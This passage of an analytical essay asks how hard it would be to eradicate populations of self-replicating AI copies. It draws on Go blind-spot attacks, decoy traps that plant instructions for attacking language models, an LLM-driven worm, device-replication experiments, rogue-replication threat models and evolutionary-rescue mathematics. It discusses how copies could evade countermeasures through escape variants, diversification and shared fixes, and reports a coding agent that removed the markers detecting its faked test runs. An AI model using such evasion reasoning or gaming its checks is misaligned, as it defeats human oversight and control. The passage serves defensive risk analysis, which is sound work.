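Both positions share the premise that one flaw can expose every copy of a program. They differ over whether the remedy is a different program or an easily made variation of the same one. People trying to stop runaway AI copies would be in the attacker's position, where the uniformity that Geer and colleagues feared would be an advantage.

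Birman and Schneider's argument then becomes a warning to those people. A uniform population is easy to maintain, so a repair that one copy works out could reach every connected copy within minutes, whereas maize growers had to wait for a new season's seed. Copies of an AI model could also be varied easily, through different instructions or random word choices. This might defeat an attack that relies on the exact text a copy is processing. It would do less against a blind spot in what the model learned, because the copies share the same weights.

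### A blind spot in Go programs

The best evidence that trained models have such blind spots comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. The attacker had unlimited access to KataGo's responses during training but could not alter KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

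The attacker beat KataGo despite playing badly enough that ordinary amateurs could beat it. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, though human players would have seen the threat easily.

The researchers then tried the attacker, unchanged, on two other strong Go programs with different weights. It won only a few per cent of the games, which is still remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. The trick itself worked much better against other programs than the trained attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. He also used it to beat other programs. Separately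 trained systems can therefore have the same blind spot, but an attack fitted to one may need adjusting before it works reliably on another.

KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested how much that and other defences helped by training a new attacker against each defended program.

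| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people had built to show the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

The defences gave some protection against the old attacks, but none withstood new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to stop a population of identical AI copies, because the blind spot survived even though skilled people tried hard to train it away. A copy trying to repair itself with stolen computing time would have a harder job than they did.

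The result would be weaker outside Go for two reasons. First, the attacker trained on a very large number of games against its target. Defenders could do this only if they had their target's weights, which would be possible for a model that anyone can download but hard for one that had been secret. Second, a Go program has to answer every move its opponent makes, so the attack always reaches it, but an AI system running on a distant machine doesn't need to read anything that defenders write.

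### Traps for an attacking model

A defender can get around the last difficulty by putting the misleading input where an attacking copy will look. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, 2024) describes a defence of this kind. It uses decoy services that look easy to break into, with instructions hidden in their replies. A language model that read those replies during an attack tended to follow the instructions, which either wasted its effort or exposed the attacker's own machine. The defence worked more than 95% of the time in tests on 2024 models. Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions better, so the rate against a current model could be lower.

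How many copies such a trap catches depends on how they behave. If 2% of the machines on a network are decoys, a copy that tries a hundred machines at random has an 87% chance of meeting at least one decoy, while a copy that tries only five has a 10% chance. Traps are therefore most likely to catch the copies that spread fastest, and they cannot catch a copy that stays on a machine it already controls.

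In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that made openly available models answer requests they would normally refuse, then tried the same strings on commercial models. An attempt succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-3.5, 54% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. As in Go, some models shared the weakness, but not all.

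### A worm that finds its own way in

WannaCry, Slammer and Conficker each relied mainly on one flaw, so a single fix protected most machines. In 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a worm that doesn't depend on one flaw. It uses a language model to examine each machine, look for weaknesses and plan an attack based on what it finds. It exploited only known kinds of weakness, such as flaws that owners had not patched, careless settings and reused passwords. The researchers ran it on an isolated virtual network of Linux and Windows computers and household devices, and withheld its code and the name of the model.

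It took about five days to reach half of the network. It was far slower than Slammer because each machine required hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders longer to respond, but they expect the advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve.

Patching does less against such a worm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten known weaknesses is present on 20% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that uses only one of them can enter 20% of machines, and fixing that weakness everywhere shuts it out completely. A worm that can use all ten can enter 89% of machines, and fixing one weakness everywhere reduces that only to 87%. On real networks the same neglected computers tend to have several weaknesses at once, which would lower the 89%, but fixing one weakness would still do less against this worm than against one that relies on it alone.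 The worm could also use newly published weaknesses within hours, so a fix would have to arrive very quickly to help.

#### What the copies still share

The worm varies only in how it enters a machine. Its copies all have the same model and program, with the same flaws. Defenders who obtained one copy could study it at leisure, as Wang and colleagues studied KataGo, and look for an input that disables it. Nobody has published such a test on this worm.

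The prototype also left regular traces in its network traffic and logins, which monitoring systems could look for. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that a later worm could use the same reasoning to avoid detection. Some defences require no knowledge of the copies. The test network let every machine contact every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Dividing the network into sections that cannot freely reach one another would have limited the spread of this worm or any other.

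Because of the worm's design, the number of infected devices also overstates the number of founders. Only machines with a suitable graphics processor could run the model. Cameras, cheap laptops and other small devices ran a lightweight program that sent requests to one of those stronger machines. A hijacked camera is thus not a founder in the strict sense, because it can't continue without a machine that runs the model. If ten strong machines served 190 weak ones, 200 devices would be infected, but at most ten could restart the population alone. Shutting down the ten would leave the other 190 without a model to direct them, unless they could find another machine that ran it.

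The worm did not depend on any AI company that could cut it off, because it ran a downloaded model on stolen hardware.

### Small models on household devices

In their device study, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examine whether a worm could run without powerful machines. They suggest that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. They expect such a population to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off, but to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days.

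Their experiments tested the parts separately. In the first, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. For the second, they bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-weight model from Google across them, since no single box had enough memory for it. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). That is about 34,000 tokens a day, perhaps a third of a short novel.

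In the third experiment, a worm had to copy itself across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Among the models with downloadable weights, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The forecast of "months" assumes small models will keep improving at their past rate, which would bring them level with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

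Critics objected mainly to the third experiment. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the worm, that its instructions told it to spread and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman had already described the success rate as an upper limit because no login was required. These are fair objections to the claim that such worms are close, but they have little bearing on how hard one would be to remove.

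Another limit of the experiment matters more for counting founders. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread on all eight machines. The claim that a real population would have no such central off switch is about a design that nobody has yet shown working from beginning to end.

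#### Counting devices and counting copies

A model split across 15 boxes is one copy, and it needs all of them. If each box has an independent 2% chance of being unplugged on a given day, the copy has about a 26% chance of losing at least one part that day. Spare boxes with duplicate pieces could protect it, but each copy would then need more boxes. Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, had more than two million, most of them television boxes, which would be enough for about 130,000 copies of 15 boxes each, with no spares. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), a network of Kimwolf's size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a processor common in data centres. Smaller models that fit on one box would allow more copies, but each would be less capable.

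Slow spread also helps defenders. A worm needs 21 doublings to grow from one device to two million. At Slammer's early pace, that would have taken three minutes, had there been enough vulnerable machines. At one doubling every three days, within the range the researchers expect, it takes about two months. Someone would have to notice the worm in that time, and it would be easy to miss while it was small.

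#### What internet providers could see

Moving a model with 26 billion weights between devices means sending about 13 gigabytes of data, even with the common compression to four bits per weight. The whole WannaCry program was under 4 megabytes. According to Stanciuc, the researchers think internet providers could detect such large transfers between devices that normally have no contact, and could then cut infected customers off from the network. This would work on any model, identical or not, because detection relies on size.

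Action by a small number of providers could also make a difference. Van Eeten, Johannes Bauer and colleagues found in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010) that the networks of 50 providers held about half of the world's infected machines. But Conficker gives reason to doubt that providers would act. The addresses of its infected machines were available for years, yet hundreds of thousands of owners still had the worm. Providers have to pay to contact customers, and they lose some of the customers they cut off.

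Zhou and Freeman also mention that each new copy of a worm might download the weights from a public website instead of receiving them from another infected device, which would look more like ordinary traffic. But every new copy would then depend on that website, whose owner could remove the file or refuse suspicious requests. Copies already running would be unaffected.

Nolan describes small models that left notes for later copies with the same weights. Success at the setting-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies can therefore become more capable without any change to the model, so defenders who had tested a trap on a first-generation copy could not be sure that it would work on one with several generations of notes.

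### Hidden clusters and last resorts

The systems considered so far run on other people's machines. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considers AI agents that have access to their own weights, earn money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on computing power. METR found no decisive barrier that would keep such a population small. It also thought that authorities would probably struggle to shut the agents down if they spread across hidden clusters, groups of machines whose owners and purpose are hard to trace.

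This view rests almost entirely on the difficulty of finding every cluster. Two clusters running the same model are equally open to an attack on that model, but that doesn't help police who don't know where the second one is. Unless the first cluster's files led them to it, they would have to find it separately. Each cluster's payments to suppliers, electricity use or fraud could reveal it at a different time. METR's conclusion is a judgement based on analysis, because no such population has existed.

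In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published in 2025 by the American policy research institute RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three more drastic measures that governments could take against a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. They could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics and power supplies over a large area. They could also shut down the global internet, or release specialised software to hunt the AI system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer found none of these options promising, because all of them might fail and could do enormous harm.

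The first two options need no list of targets, and they would affect a thousand different AI systems as much as a thousand identical ones. Their coverage would still be incomplete. Some machines would be outside the pulse or shielded from it. Without the internet, copies could no longer spread or coordinate over long distances, but a copy with its weights on its own machine and a supply of electricity could keep running, as the isolated copies of WannaCry did.

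Hunting software could exploit a shared weakness, as a worm called Welchia did on a small scale in 2003. That August, a worm called Blaster spread through a Windows flaw. Welchia soon followed through the same flaw, which let it reach the machines most likely to have Blaster. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but it also produced so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including those of the US Navy and the State Department. This method would have failed against Conficker, a worm that closed the flaw after entering a machine. Against a worm that enters each machine differently, the hunter would need the same range of methods, and its makers would have released a second self-spreading system that they might not be able to recall.

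## Copies that change

The "one founder" argument also assumes that copies stay the same, so that no changed copy, or "escape variant", resists the countermeasure. Skeleton weed survived the rust fungus used against it because two resistant forms already grew in Australia, and WannaCry survived the registration of its web address because people edited the program.

If a trap catches 99 copies in 100 by chance, the one it misses is as likely as any other to be caught next time. An escape variant, however, would keep evading the trap, and so would its copies.

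### Evolutionary rescue

In evolutionary rescue, a threatened population survives because some members already carry, or soon acquire, a trait that protects them from the threat. The population shrinks as members without the trait die off, then recovers as descendants of those with it multiply.

Let u be the chance that any one copy is an escape variant. If copies change separately, the chance that at least one variant exists among N copies is

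1 − (1 − u)^N

With u = 1 in 10,000, this is about 10% for 1,000 copies and 95% for 30,000. This value is illustrative, because nobody has measured u for AI.

This is the formula for separate chances again, with u in place of p. If a countermeasure reaches every copy and works on all the unchanged ones, a thousand unchanged copies have no better chance of surviving it than one. But each of the thousand is still a separate trial for producing a variant. Both answers can therefore be right about the same group, which counts as one founder against the original countermeasure and as many founders for escaping it.

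A variant starts as a single copy, and an accident could end it before it spreads. If each variant has a 10% chance of founding a lasting line, the chance of rescue with 30,000 copies falls from 95% to 26%. Getting back to 95% would take 300,000 copies.

Using two countermeasures at once lowers the chance of escape much further. If escaping each one takes a different, unrelated change, only 1 copy in 100 million has both changes, and the chance that 30,000 copies include one is 0.03%. Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once largely for this reason. The calculation fails if one change defeats both countermeasures. For example, switching to a different model might defeat two attacks on the old one.

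### Yeast and bacteria under stress

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested the effect of population size in *Evolutionary rescue can prevent extinction following environmental change* (2009). They exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to salt concentrations that normally kill yeast, and estimated how often resistant cells occurred. Some populations recovered within about 25 generations. Those below a clear threshold size were too small to contain resistant cells or to survive bad luck.

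The formula produces this kind of threshold without any special cause. The chance that a variant exists rises from 10% when N is 0.1/u to 95% when N is 3/u. In an experiment with populations ranging from hundreds to millions, that rise looks like a sudden jump.

In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013), Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg exposed small and large populations of bacteria to the antibiotic streptomycin. Of the small populations, 3 of 47 survived, compared with 25 of 48 large ones, whose cultures had 7.5 times the volume. If the large populations also had 7.5 times as many bacteria, and each bacterium had a separate chance of rescuing its population, the small populations' 6% survival would imply about 39% for the large ones. The actual figure was 52%, which is compatible with the prediction because the 6% is based on only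 three survivors and is very uncertain.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, gives several reasons. Estimating the chance of extinction takes many populations, tracking genetic change takes many generations, and a population in the field may recover just because conditions improved. The most convincing cases are pests that survived pesticides and bacteria that survived antibiotics.

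### How quickly a countermeasure works

A population can also produce variants while it is shrinking. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out the chance of rescue from both existing and new variants. In the letters used here, their result is approximately

E = 1 − e^(−w × N × (u + m/r))

N is the population size when the threat arrives, u is the share of members that already have the trait, and m is the chance that a member newly acquires it in one generation. The unchanged population shrinks by a fraction r each generation. A single variant founds a lasting line with probability w, which is about twice the variant's growth rate per generation when that rate is small.

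The term m/r comes from adding up the shrinking generations. If a population of 10,000 loses 1% per generation, the total number of individuals who live before it disappears is 10,000 + 9,900 + 9,801 and so on, which comes to 10,000 / 0.01, or one million. If each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of acquiring the trait, ten variants should appear. Orr and Unckless simulated a case with these values and a variant that grew by 1% per generation. Each variant has only about a 2% chance of lasting, so the formula gives the population an 18% chance of rescue.

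If the same population halved every generation, it would total only 20,000 lives. The expected number of new variants would drop from ten to 0.2, and the chance of rescue would drop to 0.4%. A countermeasure that removes AI copies slowly would likewise give them more time to change. How much that matters depends on m. For Conficker, m was zero, so six years of slow clean-up produced no variants.

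Existing variants matter more than new ones when u is larger than m/r. In *Evolutionary rescue*, Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) reviewed the theory in conservation and medicine. They found that researchers in both fields expect existing variants to contribute more under a wide range of conditions, especially when the unchanged population declines fast, but warned that these conclusions rest on a limited set of scenarios and have had little experimental testing. This theory gives defenders some reason to find out how varied a population of copies is before acting against it.

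Larger populations are not always safer. Tanaka and Wahl (2022, *Surviving environmental change*) considered a trait that is slightly harmful until the threat arrives. Chance can spread such a trait to everyone in a small population, while natural selection removes it more reliably from a larger one. In a very large population, new mutations keep supplying it. The risk of extinction can therefore be highest at intermediate sizes, and in some of their calculations a population of 10,000 was more likely to die out than one of 1,000.

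A counterpart for AI might be a spare model stored beside the main one. Copying both takes longer, which slows a copy's spread, so a population competing for machines could lose its spares just before it needed them. But Tanaka and Wahl's result assumes a population has had time to settle, which takes roughly as many generations as one divided by the mutation rate, and no AI population has existed for nearly that long.

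### When changes are not separate

The formula 1 − (1 − u)^N treats every copy as an independent trial, but copies inherit changes from the copies that made them. Suppose that one copy becomes 1,024 through ten doublings, and that each new copy has a 1-in-50,000 chance of changing when its parent makes it. The average copy is five acts of copying removed from the original, so its chance of being a variant is about 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives a 10% chance that the group contains a variant. But only 1,023 acts of copying took place, so the true chance is 2%. Variants would appear in fewer groups than the formula implies, but the groups that had any would have about five on average.

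Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found this kind of clumping in bacteria in 1943. Many of their cultures had few or no cells resistant to a virus, while some had very large numbers. In a forecast, N should therefore be the number of separate occasions on which a change could arise, and u the chance of a change on each occasion.

It is also possible that no change would defeat the countermeasure, in which case no copy can find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a change exists, and that if it does, each copy has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding it. The average chance per copy is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one of 30,000 copies finds it is about 50%, not 95%, and more copies cannot raise it above 50%. A shared loss creates the same kind of ceiling.

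A thousand AI copies that reacted to trouble in the same way would all try the same fix, which amounts to one trial. But copies that communicated could do better than independent trials. If exactly one of 10,000 possible changes works, 10,000 copies choosing independently at random would have a 63% chance of finding it. If they divided the list among themselves, they would be certain to find it.

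### How AI copies could come to differ

Organisms vary partly because their cells make mistakes when they copy DNA, but file copies of a model's weights are normally exact. A rare damaged file would be far more likely to work worse than to defeat a countermeasure. If copying were the only source of variation, u would be practically zero, and no number of copies would help. Useful variation has to come from what people or the copies do.

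| Source of difference | What changes | What it might defeat | Would copies change separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated memory | Notes, passwords, records of failures | A trap that the copy has a record of | Often, because each copy has its own history |
| Edited instructions or program | Tools, habits, traces left on a network | Searches for a known file or pattern | Yes, unless all copies take the same update |
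| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | An input fitted to the exact original weights | Probably not, because one copy could train and send out the result |
| Switching to another model | All the weights | Attacks on the old model, or a company's refusal to serve it | Not if every copy inherited the same list of alternatives |
| Deliberate diversification | Whatever the planner chooses to vary | Countermeasures the planner foresaw | No, because one plan sets the differences |

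The entries are reasoning from how these systems work, not measurements.

The table also shows why one value of u cannot work for every countermeasure. A copy that rewrites its instructions is an escape variant only if the change affects the layer under attack. For example, new instructions would not protect a copy from an attack on a blind spot in its weights, and new weights would not help if defenders switched off the machine it was renting.

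Changes of these kinds are rarely random. An agent that finds out why other copies are failing can look for a remedy, so its chance of finding one could be far above 1 in 10,000. That chance depends on how capable the model is and how much the agent knows. Copies that have stopped running can't report what happened to them, so the survivors of a sudden countermeasure would have little information to work with.

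#### Passing on a fix

In most organisms, a useful mutation spreads only as fast as its carriers reproduce. Going from one resistant cell to 30,000 takes about fifteen doublings, and the line can die out early. An AI copy that found a fix could skip this stage by sending it to all the others, much as bacteria pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria, but faster and more reliably.

In the case that Orr and Unckless simulated, ten variants should appear on average, but the chance of rescue is only 18% because each variant's line will probably die out. If the first variant could immediately pass its trait to every other member of the population, rescue would need only one variant to appear, and the chance would be above 99.9%. This is the strongest reason to think that a large number of identical copies could matter more than the same number of identical organisms.

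But copies can share a fix only if they are connected, and the connection puts them at risk of failing together. Defenders could trace or block the channel, as they did with the addresses that Conficker's copies contacted. The copies could sign their messages so that defenders couldn't forge them, but defenders could still block the channel. A faulty fix would also reach every copy. Unconnected copies avoid these risks, but each has to find its own fix.

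### Could AI evolve by natural selection?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, that AI systems may soon be capable of Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July with *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Much of their dispute is about whether AI would become selfish or dominate people, but the parts relevant to counting copies are about who controls copying, where differences come from and how countermeasures affect a varied population.

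Both sides accept that evolution can happen without genes or cells, as long as things make copies, pass on their differences, and succeed or fail partly because of those differences. The evidence includes Tierra, a system the ecologist Tom Ray wrote more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' code to avoid the work of copying, and hosts then evolved resistance. Ray started Tierra with a single ancestor, but he built in random errors, which exact copying of weights lacks.

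#### Who decides which versions spread

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the versions that spread are those best at spreading. They think current methods are moving toward ecosystem scenarios, because people can cheaply copy and modify models with downloadable weights, and many users decide which versions do well.

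Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Dogs and crops also came from the uncoordinated choices of many farmers, and a program that a criminal picks for its ability to attack serves that criminal's purpose. He and Simon Friederich had made the broader argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, which compares AI development to domestication. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes a middle position, assuming that AI systems will increasingly design their successors but that people will at first decide which systems get computing power.

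Boudry is right about downloadable models as people use them now, since a person decides to run each one. His answer would not apply to copies that rented or hijacked their own machines, and he accepts this, writing that some AI systems will plausibly "go feral" at some point through accident or malice.

#### Whether selection would weaken human control

Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or wool production that don't help the animals escape. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different, because developers select for intelligence, which lets people stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive to survive must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

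The chess example is weak because a chess program has no way to act outside the game. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals only by what they could see.

Neither answer settles how hard copies would be to remove, because software can persist without a drive to survive, as Conficker did. Escaping a countermeasure also need not take thousands of generations, since the virus in van Houte and colleagues' experiment did it within two days. Boudry's long timescale is for the evolution of new motives, so it is little help in estimating how soon an escape variant might appear.

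#### Whether imperfect control makes copies harder to stop

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control will select for the ability to get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and concludes that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe. That comparison may be too reassuring, because people write the new versions of most computer viruses, while an AI agent might change itself.

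The claim about imperfect control depends on inherited differences between copies. If a countermeasure stops 99% of identical copies and chance determines which ones survive, the survivors are no harder to stop than the rest were. But if one copy in a population of 10,000 is resistant, the same countermeasure leaves about 100 ordinary copies and the resistant one. A second round leaves about one ordinary copy and the resistant one, and after a third the resistant copy is probably the only one left. Incomplete control is therefore dangerous when the population varies, though it mostly just delays a uniform population.

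#### How close this is

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could evolve faster than organisms because it could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for random mutations. The reply to Boudry cites the Fudan and Palisade tests of self-replication as evidence that the threat is near. It describes the Palisade copying as unauthorised, although the researchers had told the models what to attack and copy. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that self-replication "is not yet a consequence of evolution".

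Boudry considers Müller and colleagues' comparison with the Wuhan outbreak overblown, because the coronavirus came from a line that had long been evolving in the wild, whereas every AI system so far has developed under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was instead that people knew the routes by which new diseases emerge and could have regulated them.

### Inherited differences in AI agents

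Some AI systems already pass on changes. Sakana AI's 2025 paper *The Darwin Gödel Machine* introduced the best-known one. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the program around it. It repeatedly picks an agent from its archive, has a model rewrite that agent's program, tests the result on coding problems and adds the new version to the archive if it still works.

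The best agent's share of solved problems rose from 20% to 50% on a set of real software faults, and from 14% to 31% on a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements were in the agent's program, such as better file-editing tools, and they still helped when the researchers ran it on a different language model. Agents can therefore inherit useful differences without any change to their weights.

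The researchers had also asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have run tests. An agent in one line got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. This resembles an escape variant, because a change to the program defeated a particular countermeasure without fixing the underlying problem. It happened in a sealed test environment where the researchers had set the scoring.

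The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system from the Saudi university KAUST, chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* reports that a high-scoring agent can have weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one. Counting only the copies that currently perform well could therefore miss the ones most likely to produce an improvement. This system also changes the program but not the model, so an attack on a blind spot in the weights would probably still work on every descendant.

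Memory can carry differences too. Nolan described small models whose later copies did better by using notes from earlier ones. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single long run. They propose that regulators check whether each system can start new instances by itself, pass on changes, produce variations and reach outside resources such as cloud servers, and whether it faces pressures that favour some versions.

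No published AI system has shown all five together outside a test. The table compares the closest cases on the three properties most necessary for natural selection, and includes two older programs for reference.

| System | Makes copies by itself | Passes on changes | What decides which versions continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, the surrounding software makes them | Yes, in the agent's program | Tests that the researchers chose |
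| Palisade's chain of copies | Yes, on machines the researchers had prepared | The researchers did not test this | Nothing, because the researchers stopped the run |
| Tierra | Yes, inside one simulated computer | Yes, including random errors | Competition for memory and processor time |
| WannaCry | Yes, on real networks | Yes, once people had edited it | Which versions the defences stopped |

As of early December 2026, no published work shows natural selection in a self-sustaining population of AI agents outside a test environment. WannaCry comes closest, but it was not an AI system, and people made its new versions.

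The most useful missing measurement is u. Researchers could run thousands of copies of one model in an isolated network, apply one countermeasure, and count how many copies found a way past it that their own copies inherited. They could then let the copies exchange messages and see how much the result changed.

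## How copy numbers should enter estimates of persistence

The chance that a population of copies still has any running after a year depends on how fast the copies multiply, how fast they end, and whether they end separately or together. Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model of AI populations deals with the first two.

### Growth when copies act alone

The model divides time into intervals. In each one, every copy makes one attempt to set up more copies and succeeds with chance q. A success adds κ (kappa) copies on average, and a fraction μ (mu) of the existing copies end. A population of N copies can therefore expect κ × q × N additions and μ × N losses, and it grows if

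q > μ / κ

The number of copies, N, multiplies both the additions and the losses, so it doesn't affect whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose a tenth of the copies end in each interval and each success adds half a copy on average. The population then grows only if copies succeed more than 20% of the time. If they succeed only 15% of the time, it shrinks by 2.5% an interval. Ten copies would fall to one in about 91 intervals and a million copies in about 546, so a population 100,000 times as large lasts only six times as long.

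### A threshold that appears with cooperation

The result changes if all the copies work together on one attempt. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching choices, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths to check. They assume that each extra step of depth solves a fixed share of the cases that are still unsolved, and that N copies can do N times the useful work of one. The chance of success then rises slowly with numbers:

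p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of size N_ref that someone has already tested, and β (beta) measures how much the copies gain from cooperation. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives a critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In one illustrative case, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, a population of more than about 463 copies would grow, although no single copy is more capable. The laboratory would see the population shrink at every size it tested.

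Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A population below the critical size, called the Allee threshold, shrinks and may die out even in a place that otherwise suits it, according to the review *The spread of non‐native species*. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing silver survived longer in a group than alone.

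The formula for separate chances can therefore underestimate a large group's chance of establishing as well as overestimate it. If one copy has a 0.1% chance, the formula gives a hundred copies a 9.5% chance. If cooperation makes N copies count as N^1.5 independent ones, the chance is 63%.

The critical size is very sensitive to the inputs. If the 16 agents succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 244. If defenders removed a quarter more copies in each interval, the break-even success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the critical size would rise to about 2,900. A modest change in how quickly people remove copies could therefore matter more than a large change in the number of copies.

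#### When copies repeat each other's work

N copies that duplicate some of each other's searches do less than N times the useful work of one copy. In a second case, Crawley and Tanaka assume that useful work grows as N^0.72, so doubling the group increases it by about 65%. This raises the critical size to about 1,714. Anyone who measured success rates directly at several group sizes would not need this correction, because the measured β would already include the duplication.

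A bottleneck, such as one message channel that every copy uses, can also limit the group's useful work. In the example, the critical size is then about 550, but if β is below about 0.026 there is no critical size and every population shrinks. If crowding makes large groups do less in total than smaller ones, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 copies grow. This case is less plausible for software, since surplus copies could stay idle or split into separate groups more easily than plants can. In the simulations of *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising arrivals to 100 individuals a year produced no more successful invasions.

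### How much evidence supports the threshold

The model assumes that the mix of copies stays the same as the population grows, that each success adds copies in proportion to the number already running, that machines and stolen logins never run short, and that the share of copies lost in each interval stays constant. Any of these assumptions could fail in practice.

That last assumption could be wrong in either direction. A large population may be easier to notice, which would raise the share lost. But if defenders can handle only a limited number of cases at a time, the share falls as the population grows. The National Academies chapter on ballast water describes a biological example, a model of water fleas that Kramer and Drake built from laboratory experiments. Without predators, the chance of establishment rose steadily with the number of fleas. When they added midge larvae, each of which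 can eat only so many fleas, small populations did much worse and the curve became S-shaped. Similarly, if a population of copies grew by 10% each interval before removals and defenders could remove 50 copies in that time, a population under 500 would shrink and one over 500 would grow, even if the copies did not cooperate.

The estimates of β rest on little data. Crawley and Tanaka used published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. One benchmark tests whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the other tests difficult web searches. Neither benchmark involves setting up more copies. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on the first benchmark, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on the second. In the illustrative case, the range for the first benchmark alone would put the critical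 size anywhere from about 90 to 1,800. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending curves fitted to three points and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

Geist, Dolnick Meyer and colleagues (2026) also started from ecological models in *The Ecology of AI Risk* and derived three indicators of AI risk from them. Neither they nor Crawley and Tanaka had a population of self-replicating AI to measure.

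### How well identical copies cooperate

Some evidence suggests that identical copies can cooperate at large scale. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions, apart from an ID number, and no agent in charge. The agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Crawley and Tanaka's formula, fitted to the first two figures, predicts 57% for the largest group, which is fairly close. But the share of tests passed on one programming task may be a poor guide to how an attempt to take over machines would go.

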